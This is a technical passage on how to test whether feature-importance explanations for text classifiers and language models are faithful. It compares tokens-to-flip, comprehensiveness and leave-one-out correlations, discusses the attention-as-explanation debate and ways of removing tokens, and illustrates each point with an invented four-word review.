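Ranking by attention often flipped the decision with fewer removals than the random order, but in many cases it needed far more than the two rankings that used gradients. Sixteen of the models had an encoder, a component that mixes information between positions before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half the test texts. In all sixteen, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

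The flips also came surprisingly late. In some models, the prediction for the median text didn't change until all or nearly all of the weights had been removed, even though there were at least five classes. This happened under every ranking tried, so a poor ranking cannot be the whole explanation.

Serrano and Smith found a likely cause by changing the encoder. Recurrent encoders, which read the whole sequence, can spread the evidence from a few words over many positions. Predictions flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix in only the two nearest words on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. On the Amazon reviews, even the worst of the four rankings then needed more than half the words for only 12.4 per cent of texts. Attention also did about as well as the gradient ranking in these models, or better. A high count can thus result from how a network distributes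 information, so comparing counts between two networks does not show which has the better explanations.

### Removing only the top token

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, used the fraction of tokens that must be removed to flip a prediction and a simpler measure, the percentage of test texts whose prediction flips when only the top-ranked token is removed. A higher percentage is better. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they removed tokens from the input itself.

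The one-token version needs only one extra model run per text, but it gives little information about a text with repeated evidence. In the four-token review, no single removal flips the prediction, so every ranking fails. Flips were also uncommon in practice. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked tokens by attention multiplied by its gradient, removing the top token flipped 24.1 per cent of predictions on SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences, but only 4.3 per cent on MIMIC, a dataset of long hospital discharge summaries. Chan and colleagues point out that the measure cannot distinguish between the many explanations whose top token does not flip the prediction.

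The one-token version can also give a different result from the full count. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested TaSc, a change to the classifier that scales each attention weight by a learned score for the word itself, regardless of context. They compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained with the simplest form of TaSc, ranking tokens by attention weight alone. For one of their two types of attention, TaSc did worse on the one-token test, where the share of flips fell from 8.4 to 7.3 per cent, but better on the full count, where the fraction of tokens needed for a flip fell from .44 to .39. The other type of attention showed the same pattern. TaSc seems to have made the top token a slightly worse choice while improving the ranking as a whole.

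Chrysostomou and Aletras highlight the results from ranking tokens by attention multiplied by its gradient. On ADR, a dataset of tweets, some of which report an adverse drug reaction, the average fraction of tokens needed to flip the prediction fell from .77 to .34. On MIMIC, the average number of tokens needed fell from 220 to 44. The MIMIC texts average 2,180 words, so the number needed fell from about a tenth of the text to a fiftieth.

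These comparisons are between differently trained models, however, and the new models' decisions may simply be easier to flip. Chrysostomou and Aletras's other results suggest that this accounts for much of the gain. For one recurrent network on ADR, integrated gradients, which does not use attention, had to remove .80 of the tokens to flip the ordinary model's prediction. On the model trained with TaSc it had to remove only .34, close to the .32 for the attention-based ranking. Much of the apparent advantage over integrated gradients therefore disappears when both methods explain the same model.

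When fewer tokens are needed to flip a prediction, the explanation may be better or the model's decision may be more fragile, and a random ranking for each model would help to separate the two. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) included one for ordinarily trained BERT-type models on five datasets. Random removal flipped the prediction after .44 to .67 of the tokens on average, and ranking by attention reduced this to between .25 and .55. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave .65 on SST, against .66 for random order, and .55 on a dataset of tweets, against .54. Without the random baseline, readers could not tell that these two results were practically no better than chance. The paper also proposes a new training method, which reduced the fraction of tokens needed with attention from .40 to .19 on the MultiRC reading-comprehension task. The random figure of .44 comes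 from the ordinary model, so it cannot be used to determine how much of that reduction came from a better ranking.

For long texts, an evaluator can reduce the number of runs by removing tokens in blocks, for example 5 per cent of the text at a time. The test then takes at most twenty runs, but the result is coarser. On a MIMIC text of average length, each block would contain 109 tokens, so flips at 44 and 100 tokens would both count as .05. The test would also miss a flip that reverses within the same block.

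### How flips relate to comprehensiveness

Tokens-to-flip and comprehensiveness run the model on the same kind of input, a text without its top-ranked tokens. The connection becomes exact if comprehensiveness records only whether the class changed. Let $n$ be the number of tokens in the text. For each $k$, let $f_k$ be 1 if the model predicts a different class after the top $k$ tokens are gone, and 0 if it still predicts the original class. Averaging over all lengths from 0 to $n-1$ gives

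$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} f_k.$$

Suppose the prediction first flips after $t$ removals and then stays flipped. The terms from $k=0$ to $k=t-1$ are 0, and the remaining $n-t$ terms are 1. Therefore

$$F = \frac{n-t}{n} = 1 - \frac{t}{n},$$

which is 1 minus the fraction of tokens needed for a flip. For the ranking A, B, C, D, the four terms are 0, 0, 1, 1, and their average is .50, or 1 − 2/4. For C, B, A, D, the terms are 0, 0, 0, 1, and the average is .25, or 1 − 3/4.

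The equality fails if the prediction returns to the original class along the way. For example, if the prediction for a ten-token text flips after three removals, returns after five and flips again after eight, tokens-to-flip is three, and 1 minus the fraction of tokens removed is .70. But only the lengths 3, 4, 8 and 9 contribute a 1 to the average, so the average is .40. It is lower because it includes the lengths at which the prediction had returned to the original class, while tokens-to-flip depends only on the first flip.

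Sun defines comprehensiveness by such changes of prediction, so in that thesis the word means something close to tokens-to-flip, whereas in ERASER it means a fall in probability. Sun's printed formula sums the $n$ terms from 0 to $n-1$ but divides by $n-1$, which gives .67 and .33 for the two rankings above instead of .50 and .25. This changes the published number but not the order of rankings for a given text. Sun also compares tokens with longer spans of text and matches the number of tokens removed to the length of the spans. A single step can then remove several tokens, so the link to tokens-to-flip is only approximate.

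### Changes that fall short of a flip

Tokens-to-flip records only the predicted class, so it discards information about confidence. The rankings C, B, A, D and D, A, B, C both score three, because the prediction flips after three removals in either order. But the second ranking begins with "slow", whose removal makes the model more confident. Average comprehensiveness over one, two and three tokens is .34 for the first ranking and only .12 for the second.

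The count also depends on the starting probability. With two classes, a fall from .51 to .49 flips the prediction, but the much larger fall from .99 to .51 does not. Nguyen found that flipping the prediction took more deletions on film reviews the network had classified more confidently. The rank correlation between confidence and switching point, which would be 1 if both ordered the reviews identically, was .81 for the gradient ranking and .93 for LIME with 500 samples. A difference in average counts between two models may therefore reflect their confidence as well as the quality of their explanations.

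Predictions can also flip too easily. Serrano and Smith restrict their conclusions to classification because changing a decision there is often hard. When a model chooses its output from a very large set, as in translation, almost any removal might change it, so a flip is weak evidence that the removed token mattered.

### Predictions that never flip

Some predictions never flip, even when every token has been removed. Chan and colleagues give these a fraction of 1, the same score as a flip on the last token. Serrano and Smith leave such texts out. This choice can change the average considerably. If eight texts flip at .30 and two never flip, the average is .30 without those two and .44 with them scored as 1.

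Leaving texts out can also distort a comparison of rankings. The prediction for a text may flip under one ranking but not under another. If the evaluator drops that text only from the second ranking's average, the average omits that ranking's worst failure and makes it look better than it should. Both averages should cover the same texts.

Chan and colleagues give one reason a prediction may not flip: the model may predict the same class for an empty input. The example classifier gives the empty text a .40 probability of "positive", so its default class is "negative". A positive prediction must therefore flip by the time the last token is removed, but a negative one may never flip.

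The classifier labels the shorter review "cast slow" negative with a probability of .70. The label stays negative after removing "slow" (probability .55), "cast" (.85) or both (.60). Neither ranking of the two words produces a flip, so both rankings get the worst possible score of 1, even though "slow" is clearly the reason for the verdict. Comprehensiveness does separate the words, at .15 for "slow" and −.15 for "cast".

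The same thing can happen when some text remains. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two sentences that differ only in their last word. The model classifies the one ending in "good" as positive and the one ending in "bad" as negative, and an explanation method correctly picks the last word in both. Removing that word makes the sentences identical, so the model must give them the same class. The prediction therefore flips for only one sentence, and the correct explanation of the other appears to fail. The paper proposes changing the selected words to other values instead of erasing them.

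The default class may also help explain the high fractions on ADR. A tweet that reports no drug reaction has few words whose removal would make a classifier detect one, so many of these predictions may rarely flip. An evaluator can check this by running the model on an empty input and reporting results separately for each original class. A ranking method may explain positive and negative predictions equally well even if it flips the positive ones quickly and almost never flips the negative ones.

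## Removing one token at a time

In tokens-to-flip, each removal comes on top of the earlier ones. In leave-one-out, the evaluator puts each token back before removing the next, so every measurement starts from the full text:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of the original class.
2. Remove one token, run the model on the rest and record how far that probability falls.
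3. Put the token back and repeat step 2 for every other token.
4. Correlate the drops with the importance scores under test.

In the notation used for comprehensiveness, the drop for token $i$ is

$$d_i = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus \{i\})_j.$$

For the invented review, which the model labels positive with a probability of .90, the drops are:

| Token removed | Text left | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
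|---|---|---|---|
| A "brilliant" | wonderful cast slow | .88 | .02 |
| B "wonderful" | brilliant cast slow | .86 | .04 |
| C "cast" | brilliant wonderful slow | .82 | .08 |
| D "slow" | brilliant wonderful cast | .97 | −.07 |

Leave-one-out therefore ranks the tokens C, B, A, D, and an explanation does well if its importance scores put them in the same order.

### Counting pairs that agree

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. It goes through every pair of tokens and checks whether both rankings put the same one first. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree and there are no ties among the $n$ tokens,

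$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give a correlation $\tau$ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0, so the test needs no separate random baseline. Intermediate values are easier to interpret as the share of pairs that agree, which is $(1+\tau)/2$. For example, a correlation of .34 means that 67 per cent of pairs agree, compared with an average of 50 per cent for random rankings.

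The ranking A, B, C, D puts the two words of praise first. Its six pairs compare with leave-one-out as follows:

| Pair | Ranked higher in A, B, C, D | Larger drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | disagree |
| A and C | A | C | disagree |
| A and D | A | A | agree |
| B and C | B | C | disagree |
| B and D | B | B | agree |
| C and D | C | C | agree |

Three pairs agree and three disagree, so $\tau = 0$, the average for a random ranking. The ranking C, B, A, D scores 1, the maximum. Yet A, B, C, D has the higher average comprehensiveness (.46 against .34), and removing tokens in that order flips the prediction after two removals instead of three.

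### Redundant words

The conflict arises because "brilliant" and "wonderful" are redundant. When either is removed alone, the other still supports the prediction, so "cast", which has no substitute, ranks highest.

Leave-one-out and comprehensiveness are closely related. The drop for a token is exactly the comprehensiveness of a rationale that contains only that token. For a larger rationale, comprehensiveness is a sum of successive drops, each measured after the earlier removals:

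$$\text{comprehensiveness}(\{A,B\}) = \underbrace{(.90 - .88)}_{\text{remove A}} + \underbrace{(.88 - .30)}_{\text{then remove B}} = .60.$$

Removing "wonderful" lowers the probability by .04 if "brilliant" is present and by .58 if it is absent. Leave-one-out measures only the .04. Tokens interact when the effect of removing one depends on which others are present. The drops from removing single tokens add up to the comprehensiveness of every possible set only if no tokens interact. For a particular set, they might still add up because interactions of opposite sign cancel.

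| Rationale | Sum of the single drops | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | .06 | .60 |
| A, C | .10 | .18 |
| A, D | −.05 | −.03 |
| B, C | .12 | .20 |
| B, D | −.03 | −.02 |
| C, D | .01 | −.05 |

The sum is off by .08 or less for five of the six pairs. It is far off only for the pair that determines the decision.

Interaction can also make the sum of the drops too large. In the second invented review, "not bad", the probability of "positive" is .85. It falls by .75 without "not" and by .50 without "bad", for a total of 1.25. Removing both words can't lower the probability by more than .85. Each drop includes the loss of a meaning that the two words express together, so the sum counts that loss twice.

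A large drop shows that the prediction depended on the token, given everything else in the text. A drop near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may still have used the token.

### Attention weights put to the test

Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known use of leave-one-out as a test in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, so they compared them with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Their main models used a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions before the attention layer. For contrast, they also trained models with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

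Jain and Wallace measured the change in output by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the absolute value of the drop. Attention weights cannot be negative, so ignoring the sign is reasonable for them, but it affects the result. In the running example, the drop for "slow" becomes .07 instead of −.07, and the order changes to C, D, B, A. The correlation for the ranking A, B, C, D falls from 0 to −.67. A method whose scores separate evidence for a class from evidence against it requires the signed drop.

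The next table gives the average Kendall correlation between attention and leave-one-out for the recurrent models. Multiple figures in a row are for separate classes or for the three bAbI tasks. The last column is the share of texts for which the correlation was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Correlation | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of review sentences | 19 | .34, .33 | .47, .47 |
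| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 179 | .30, .31 | .99, .98 |
| ADR | Drug reactions in tweets | 20 | .29, .40 | .44, .69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 115 | .05, .14 | .28, .51 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | .35, .32 | .80, .73 |
| MIMIC, diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital notes | 1,858 | .44, .38 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| MIMIC, anaemia | Acute or chronic | 2,188 | .42, .44 | 1.00, 1.00 |
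| CNN | Questions about news articles | 761 | .16 | .95 |
| bAbI | Questions needing 1, 2 or 3 facts | 8, 67, 421 | .23, .11, .31 | .45, .40, .94 |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 14 | .44, .43, .44 | .60, .59, .61 |

Statistical significance here mostly reflects the length of the text. Correlations of about .44 were significant for every anaemia note but for only about 60 per cent of the SNLI pairs, because a long text has many more tokens to compare. The size of the correlation is more informative, and even the highest correlation in the table means that 28 per cent of pairs of tokens were in the wrong order.

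Leave-one-out correlated more strongly with gradients than with attention, by over .2 on average, with SNLI as the only exception. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out was also about .375 higher on average with the simple encoder than with the recurrent one. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the recurrent encoder mixes information between positions.

### Noise from words that hardly matter

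Kendall's correlation gives every pair of tokens the same weight, including pairs in which neither token matters. Suppose three words in a text of 20 tokens decide the prediction, and the other 17 have tiny drops in an essentially arbitrary order. Of the 190 pairs, 136 are between two unimportant tokens. A ranking that puts the three important words first, in the right order, and shuffles the rest will have an average correlation of only $54/190 = .28$. Several of the figures in the table are close to this, even though such a ranking would be a good explanation.

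*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) makes this criticism of Jain and Wallace's measure and calls the resulting correlations misleading. It uses Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the scores themselves and so gives less weight to tiny differences at the bottom of the ranking.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge the noise from irrelevant words but doubt that it explains their results, because it should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out and affected the simple encoder. This is a good argument against noise as the whole explanation. It doesn't show that attention gets the important words wrong, however, since gradients might do better mainly in the lower part of the ranking. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention and the other measures agree strongly on the top few words. Testing this would require choosing how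 many words to include and finding a way to correlate two lists that may not contain the same words.

In long texts, by contrast, agreement about a few important words adds little to the correlation. If only three words of a 179-token film review mattered, perfect agreement about them would contribute .03. The correlation of .30 on IMDB must therefore come largely from agreement about many other words, so it is weak evidence that the most important words received the most attention.

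### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They call the correlation results convincing and object mainly to a second set of experiments, in which Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and found that the prediction often barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that these weights are not a real alternative, because they were found separately for each text rather than computed by the network as usual.

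One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks does bear on the leave-one-out results. They retrained the classifiers with equal attention on all positions and compared F1 scores. F1 fell only from .942 to .934 on 20 Newsgroups and from .964 to .960 on AG News. They conclude that these two datasets are poor test cases, because a model that hardly needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Excluding these datasets removes the lowest classification correlations, .05 and .14 on 20 Newsgroups. Correlations on the remaining classification tasks still range only from .29 to .44, so the general finding holds.

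They also propose testing the attention weights from a trained recurrent model by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 of .753 with these weights, .699 when it learned its own, and .404 when all words counted equally. The attention weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful to the second model even if the first model didn't rely on it for a particular prediction, so this result is compatible with the weak correlations.

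### When the standard is also a contestant

Leave-one-out is itself an explanation method, the "word omission" ranking that Nguyen compared with LIME. If we also use it as the standard, word omission gets a perfect score on any model by definition, and other methods score well to the extent that they imitate it. The same applies to Chan and colleagues' test of the version with Pearson's correlation, which included word omission among the explanation methods.

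A bad explanation can therefore get a perfect score. In the running example, the ranking C, B, A, D gets one, even though it puts "cast" above both words of praise. Jain and Wallace say that they do not consider gradients or leave-one-out to be the ground truth, and that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective. They base their case on attention's poor agreement with several measures at once. But a low correlation between two methods cannot by itself show which of them is wrong.

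The reliability of leave-one-out as a standard depends on how much the tokens interact. Removing words one at a time recovered the true ranking for Nguyen's linear classifier, but it may not do so for a network that combines words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure much like comprehensiveness, the fall in log-probability when the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the input are removed. No method can beat leave-one-out on this measure when $k = 1$, but that is not guaranteed for larger $k$. With $k = 2$ in the running example, leave-one-out picks "cast" and "wonderful", whose removal lowers the probability by .20, while removing "brilliant" and "wonderful" lowers it by .60.

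### Fewer runs for long contexts

The correlation test needs a run for every token, so in Chan and colleagues' experiments it took an average of 20 runs per text on SST and 193 on IMDB, compared with five for comprehensiveness. This is practical for a small classifier but becomes a serious obstacle when a large language model answers a question from many documents in its prompt. Most of the recent work on reducing the computation concerns this setting, known as context attribution.

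Researchers in this area usually remove whole sentences or paragraphs, called sources. Since the output is a written response and not a class, they measure the fall in the log-probability of that response. With $R$ for the response, $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the context and $s_i$ for a source, the leave-one-out score is

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

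- **Caching.** In most language models, the internal results for a position depend only on the text before it. When the evaluator removes the tenth paragraph, the results for the first nine can be reused. In theory this halves the work; in practice the speed-up was about 1.6 times.
- **Working from large units to small.** The evaluator first removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest drops and then removes sentences only within those.
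- **A smaller model.** A model from the same family calculates the drops for the large model's response. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the drops from an 8-billion-parameter model had a Pearson correlation of .94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model the figure was .88.

Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the result is faithful to the large model's leave-one-out scores. That is the right standard for an approximation, but meeting it doesn't show whether those scores explain the response.

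The second shortcut assumes that the drops for the sentences in a paragraph add up to roughly the drop for the whole paragraph. Liu and colleagues checked this on HotpotQA and found a correlation of .97, so interactions within paragraphs seem to be limited there, at least on average. The assumption can still fail for individual paragraphs, and the check doesn't cover duplication between paragraphs. If two paragraphs state the same answer, removing either one may change little, and the first stage could discard both.

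Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, aim to estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of evaluations that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. They give each source a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). Raising the weight gradually reduces the model's attention to that source. The log-probability of the response changes smoothly with these weights, so its slopes and curvature at the full prompt can be used to predict the effect of removing a source completely. A single backward pass gives the slope for every source. The higher-order terms are too numerous to calculate, so the method estimates them from random combinations of the weights.

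This takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, and each evaluation requires more computation than an ordinary run. The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found that these terms did shrink quickly over the first four orders in a 1-billion-parameter model, but they tested only one prompt with 12 passages. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing the 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

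Better estimates of leave-one-out do not solve the problem of redundancy, which can mislead some applications. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses AttriBoT's scores to decide whether the model took information from a source in the prompt or already had it from training. The rule sets negative drops to zero, divides the rest by their sum and credits the prompt if a source's share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of sources. If we apply it to the four words of the running example, the threshold is .25 and the share for "brilliant" is .02/.14, or .14. We would wrongly conclude that the model did not need the word because of what it already knew, when "wonderful" had made up for its removal.

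### Removing random combinations

ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, also needs fewer runs than leave-one-out, but it estimates a different quantity. It removes random subsets of the sources, about half of them at a time, and fits a linear model that predicts the response's log-odds from which sources are present. The model's weights are the importance scores. The fitting favours models in which most weights are zero, because a response typically depends on only a few sources. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for a close fit, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99, including the run on the original text.

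We can see how this changes the treatment of redundant words in a simplified version, which fits an ordinary linear model to the probabilities for all 16 selections of words in the running example. Each word's weight is then the average probability with the word minus the average without it.

| Token | Leave-one-out drop | Weight in the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| A "brilliant" | .02 | .285 |
| B "wonderful" | .04 | .300 |
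| C "cast" | .08 | .095 |
| D "slow" | −.07 | −.125 |

The words of praise now rank highest. "Wonderful" is missing from half of the selections, and in those "brilliant" makes a large difference. The linear fit still can't express that the two words replace each other, because it has only one weight per word. The drawback is that many of the texts used to fit the weights are heavily cut.

Random removals are still slow for long prompts. When *TracLLM* (2025) tested how well different methods find malicious instructions hidden in long documents, ContextCite took between 77 and 620 seconds, depending on the model and dataset. A gradient method took less than seven seconds with one of the models, but at most 12 per cent of the passages it picked out were correct. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's procedure to individual tokens, which makes the number of sources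 even larger.

Another approach is to train an estimator to predict the effect of a removal without performing it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for a model that reasons about images. For each part of the model's written reasoning and each region of the image, it collects the average attention weight from every attention head, the units that each calculate their own set of weights. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads yields 1,152 numbers, which the estimator uses to predict the effect of blocking that region. The model already calculates these weights, so collecting them adds negligible computation. The method can work even if attention doesn't equal importance, as long as it helps predict the effect of a removal. But the training examples all come from cases in which the model answered correctly, so the estimator may be less reliable for wrong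 answers, which are often the ones people most want explained.

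## Choosing how to remove a token

The table for the invented review gives one probability for "cast slow", but with a real model the probability may depend on whether the evaluator deletes "brilliant" and "wonderful", replaces them with a symbol or blanks out their representation inside the network.

The choice matters because removing words both takes away evidence and leaves a text unlike those the model was trained on, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from .90 to .30 when "brilliant wonderful" is removed. Some of that fall may come from the lost praise, and some from how this classifier treats any two-word fragment.

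Leave-one-out damages the text least, and tokens-to-flip damages it more with every removal. When the rationale is short, sufficiency does the most damage, because the model sees only a fragment. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, kept between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens for sufficiency and between 50 and 95 per cent for comprehensiveness.

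### What an unfamiliar input does to a score

The usual complaint, which Hooker and colleagues made in 2019, is that nobody can tell whether a model did worse because it lost information or because the input had become strange. Hase and colleagues find this complaint too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the tokens undoubtedly caused the output to change. Asking what the model would have predicted if the reduced text had been familiar means asking about another model with different training data.

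Hase and colleagues argue that people who see a word highlighted assume the model has learned to treat it as evidence. But the model has learned nothing about inputs unlike anything in training, so its output on them depends largely on its random initial weights and its designers' settings. Scores that depend on such inputs therefore reflect those weights and settings, which readers neither expect nor want. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, the term Jacovi and Goldberg had used for systems like the one that misread the review of the film about Iran.

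Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, the evaluator replaces the word with a mask symbol, so every input becomes the same lone symbol, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. Suppose one training run happens to give the symbol a .20 probability of "positive" and another gives it .70. If both models give a word a .95 probability of "positive", its comprehensiveness is .75 in the first model and .25 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

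In this example, the accident shifts every score for a given model and class by the same amount, so it cannot change which explanation scores best. In longer texts it could change the ranking, because its effect can depend on which words are removed.

### Deletion, symbols and blanks

The table shows five ways to remove "brilliant" and "wonderful" from the invented review.

| Operator | What the model receives | What stays intact | New assumption |
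|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | cast slow | Only real words | The model can handle a shortened text in which distant words are now neighbours |
| Mask or unknown-word symbol | (symbol) (symbol) cast slow | Length and word positions | The model treats the symbol as a blank |
| Zeroed embedding | Two vectors of zeros, then "cast slow" | Length and word positions | A vector of zeros means "nothing here" to the network |
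| Zeroed attention | The full text, but no position can draw on the first two words | The text and word positions | The network can work around gaps |
| Replacement text | For example, "local evening cast slow" | Length, and only real words | The new words are not evidence for any class |

Deletion is the simplest method, but it can create a new meaning. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which is clearly negative. Ge and colleagues instead use a zeroed embedding or the unknown-word symbol, citing a warning in Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 paper that cutting out a phrase might make a network's feature extraction behave strangely.

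Hase and colleagues compared the operators on SST-2 (the two-class version of SST's review sentences) and SNLI's sentence pairs. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random seeds, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from the test texts. Since every operator removed the same tokens, they attribute any difference in accuracy to the operator. Mask symbols and zeroed attention reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, zeroing embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask symbols did. With RoBERTa on the same data, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than zeroing attention did.

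Replacement text did worst, regularly scoring more than ten points below the best operator. The version in this experiment fills the gap with words that are likely under a language model and averages the classifier's predictions over them. A plausible word can be evidence for the wrong class, which lowers accuracy even in a natural sentence, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the filled-in texts were unusual inputs for the classifier.

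BERT and RoBERTa are better suited to masks because their original training consisted largely of predicting masked words. Most current language models generate text from left to right, and models of this kind usually have no such training.

### How often each operator produces strange text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered texts were out-of-distribution for Gemma-2b, a left-to-right model from Google. They took 200 original texts and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. They used six explanation methods to choose which words to alter, from 10 to 50 per cent of each text, and counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the originals.

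The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of out-of-distribution texts across the six methods. The "instruction-tuned" model follows general instructions and was not trained on the task. The "fine-tuned" model was trained for each dataset.

| Operator | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, AG News | Fine-tuned, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word symbol | 97.3–100 | 98.0–99.9 | 0.6–3.8 |
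| Mask symbol | 93.3–99.5 | 85.7–98.2 | 0.0–5.2 |
| Zeroed attention | 62.6–80.9 | 50.8–79.1 | 0.0–5.1 |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8 | 11.5–74.9 | 0.3–8.8 |
| Text written by an editor model | 0.7–10.9 | 4.5–7.8 | 0.4–4.1 |

Masks and unknown-word symbols almost always produced strange inputs for the instruction-tuned model, so the two operators that Hase and colleagues recommend for BERT-type classifiers are poor choices here.

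For deletion, the variation in the rate between explanation methods is as important as its level. On SST-2, the rate was 19.9 per cent when one of the gradient methods chose the words and 81.4 per cent when KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, chose them. Two methods can remove the same number of words and damage the text to very different degrees. This confounds comparisons between methods, because a method could score higher on comprehensiveness by selecting words whose absence makes a sentence incoherent.

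After fine-tuning, every rate is below 9 per cent (last column), and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to corrupted input. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to notice odd text, so the rates may be low partly because the models are worse at noticing it. Hase and colleagues' classifiers were also fine-tuned, and their accuracy still depended on how tokens were removed.

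### Letting a second model fill the gaps

The editor models in the last row of the table learned to restore texts with 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens masked, given the text's label. During a test, the evaluator masks the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens and gives the editor the classifier's second-ranked label. The editor then fills the gaps with words that fit that label. If the prediction does not flip, the evaluator masks another 10 per cent, up to half the text. An explanation method does well if the prediction flips early.

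This is tokens-to-flip with rewriting instead of removal. It keeps the text natural, but the editor adds evidence for the other class as well as removing evidence for the original one. In the invented review, an editor that received only the position of "cast" could write "brilliant wonderful awful slow". If the prediction flipped, "cast" would appear decisive, even though the model had barely used it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

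They also checked whether the choice of operator changed the ranking of the explanation methods. The rankings under all operators correlated strongly for the fine-tuned model, but only those from the three editors did for the instruction-tuned model. This is good evidence that the other operators disagree, but weaker evidence that the editors are right, because all three had the same kind of training and the same instruction to aim for the other label, so they could share a bias.

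### Comparing with random rationales under two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, fill each gap with tokens meant to be neutral, drawn from other texts in the dataset after excluding words that indicate a class. In their example, the text is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". Keeping the rationale and replacing the rest gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which isn't fluent but has roughly the original length and contains only real words. They run every test both with these replacements and with deletion.

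Under each operator, a randomisation test compares the rationale with chance:

1. Keep the rationale, here the top 20 per cent of tokens, and delete or replace everything else. Record how much of the original prediction survives.
2. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and treat each in the same way.
3. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the rationale beats.
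4. Calculate the probability of doing this well by luck,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}.$$

A rationale that beats 46 of the 50 sets has a win rate of 92 per cent and a $p$ of 5/51, or about .10. Even one that beats all 50 has a $p$ of 1/51, or about .02, so the result from a single text is rarely conclusive. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts per dataset.

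The invented review has six possible pairs of words. "Brilliant slow" preserves a probability of .70 and beats only "cast slow", so its expected win rate is 17 per cent. "Brilliant wonderful" beats all five other pairs, but its expected win rate is only 83 per cent because one random draw in six picks the same pair. Even the best rationale therefore cannot reach 100 per cent in very short texts.

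Like any random baseline, this one corrects for the damage that all removals cause. It can't correct for damage that depends on which words remain, and the Gemma results show that this damage can be large. Repeating the test with a second removal operator partly checks for it.

In the film example, the win rate was 92 per cent with deletion and 68 per cent with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty then compared the two operators on attention scores from seven language models on four datasets. In 5 of the 28 combinations, changing the operator moved the win rate across their 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence. Most differences were small. For the short-text datasets, they report a median gap of 1.7 percentage points and a mean of 4.6.

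The largest gap came from Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs:

| Model and dataset | Method | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
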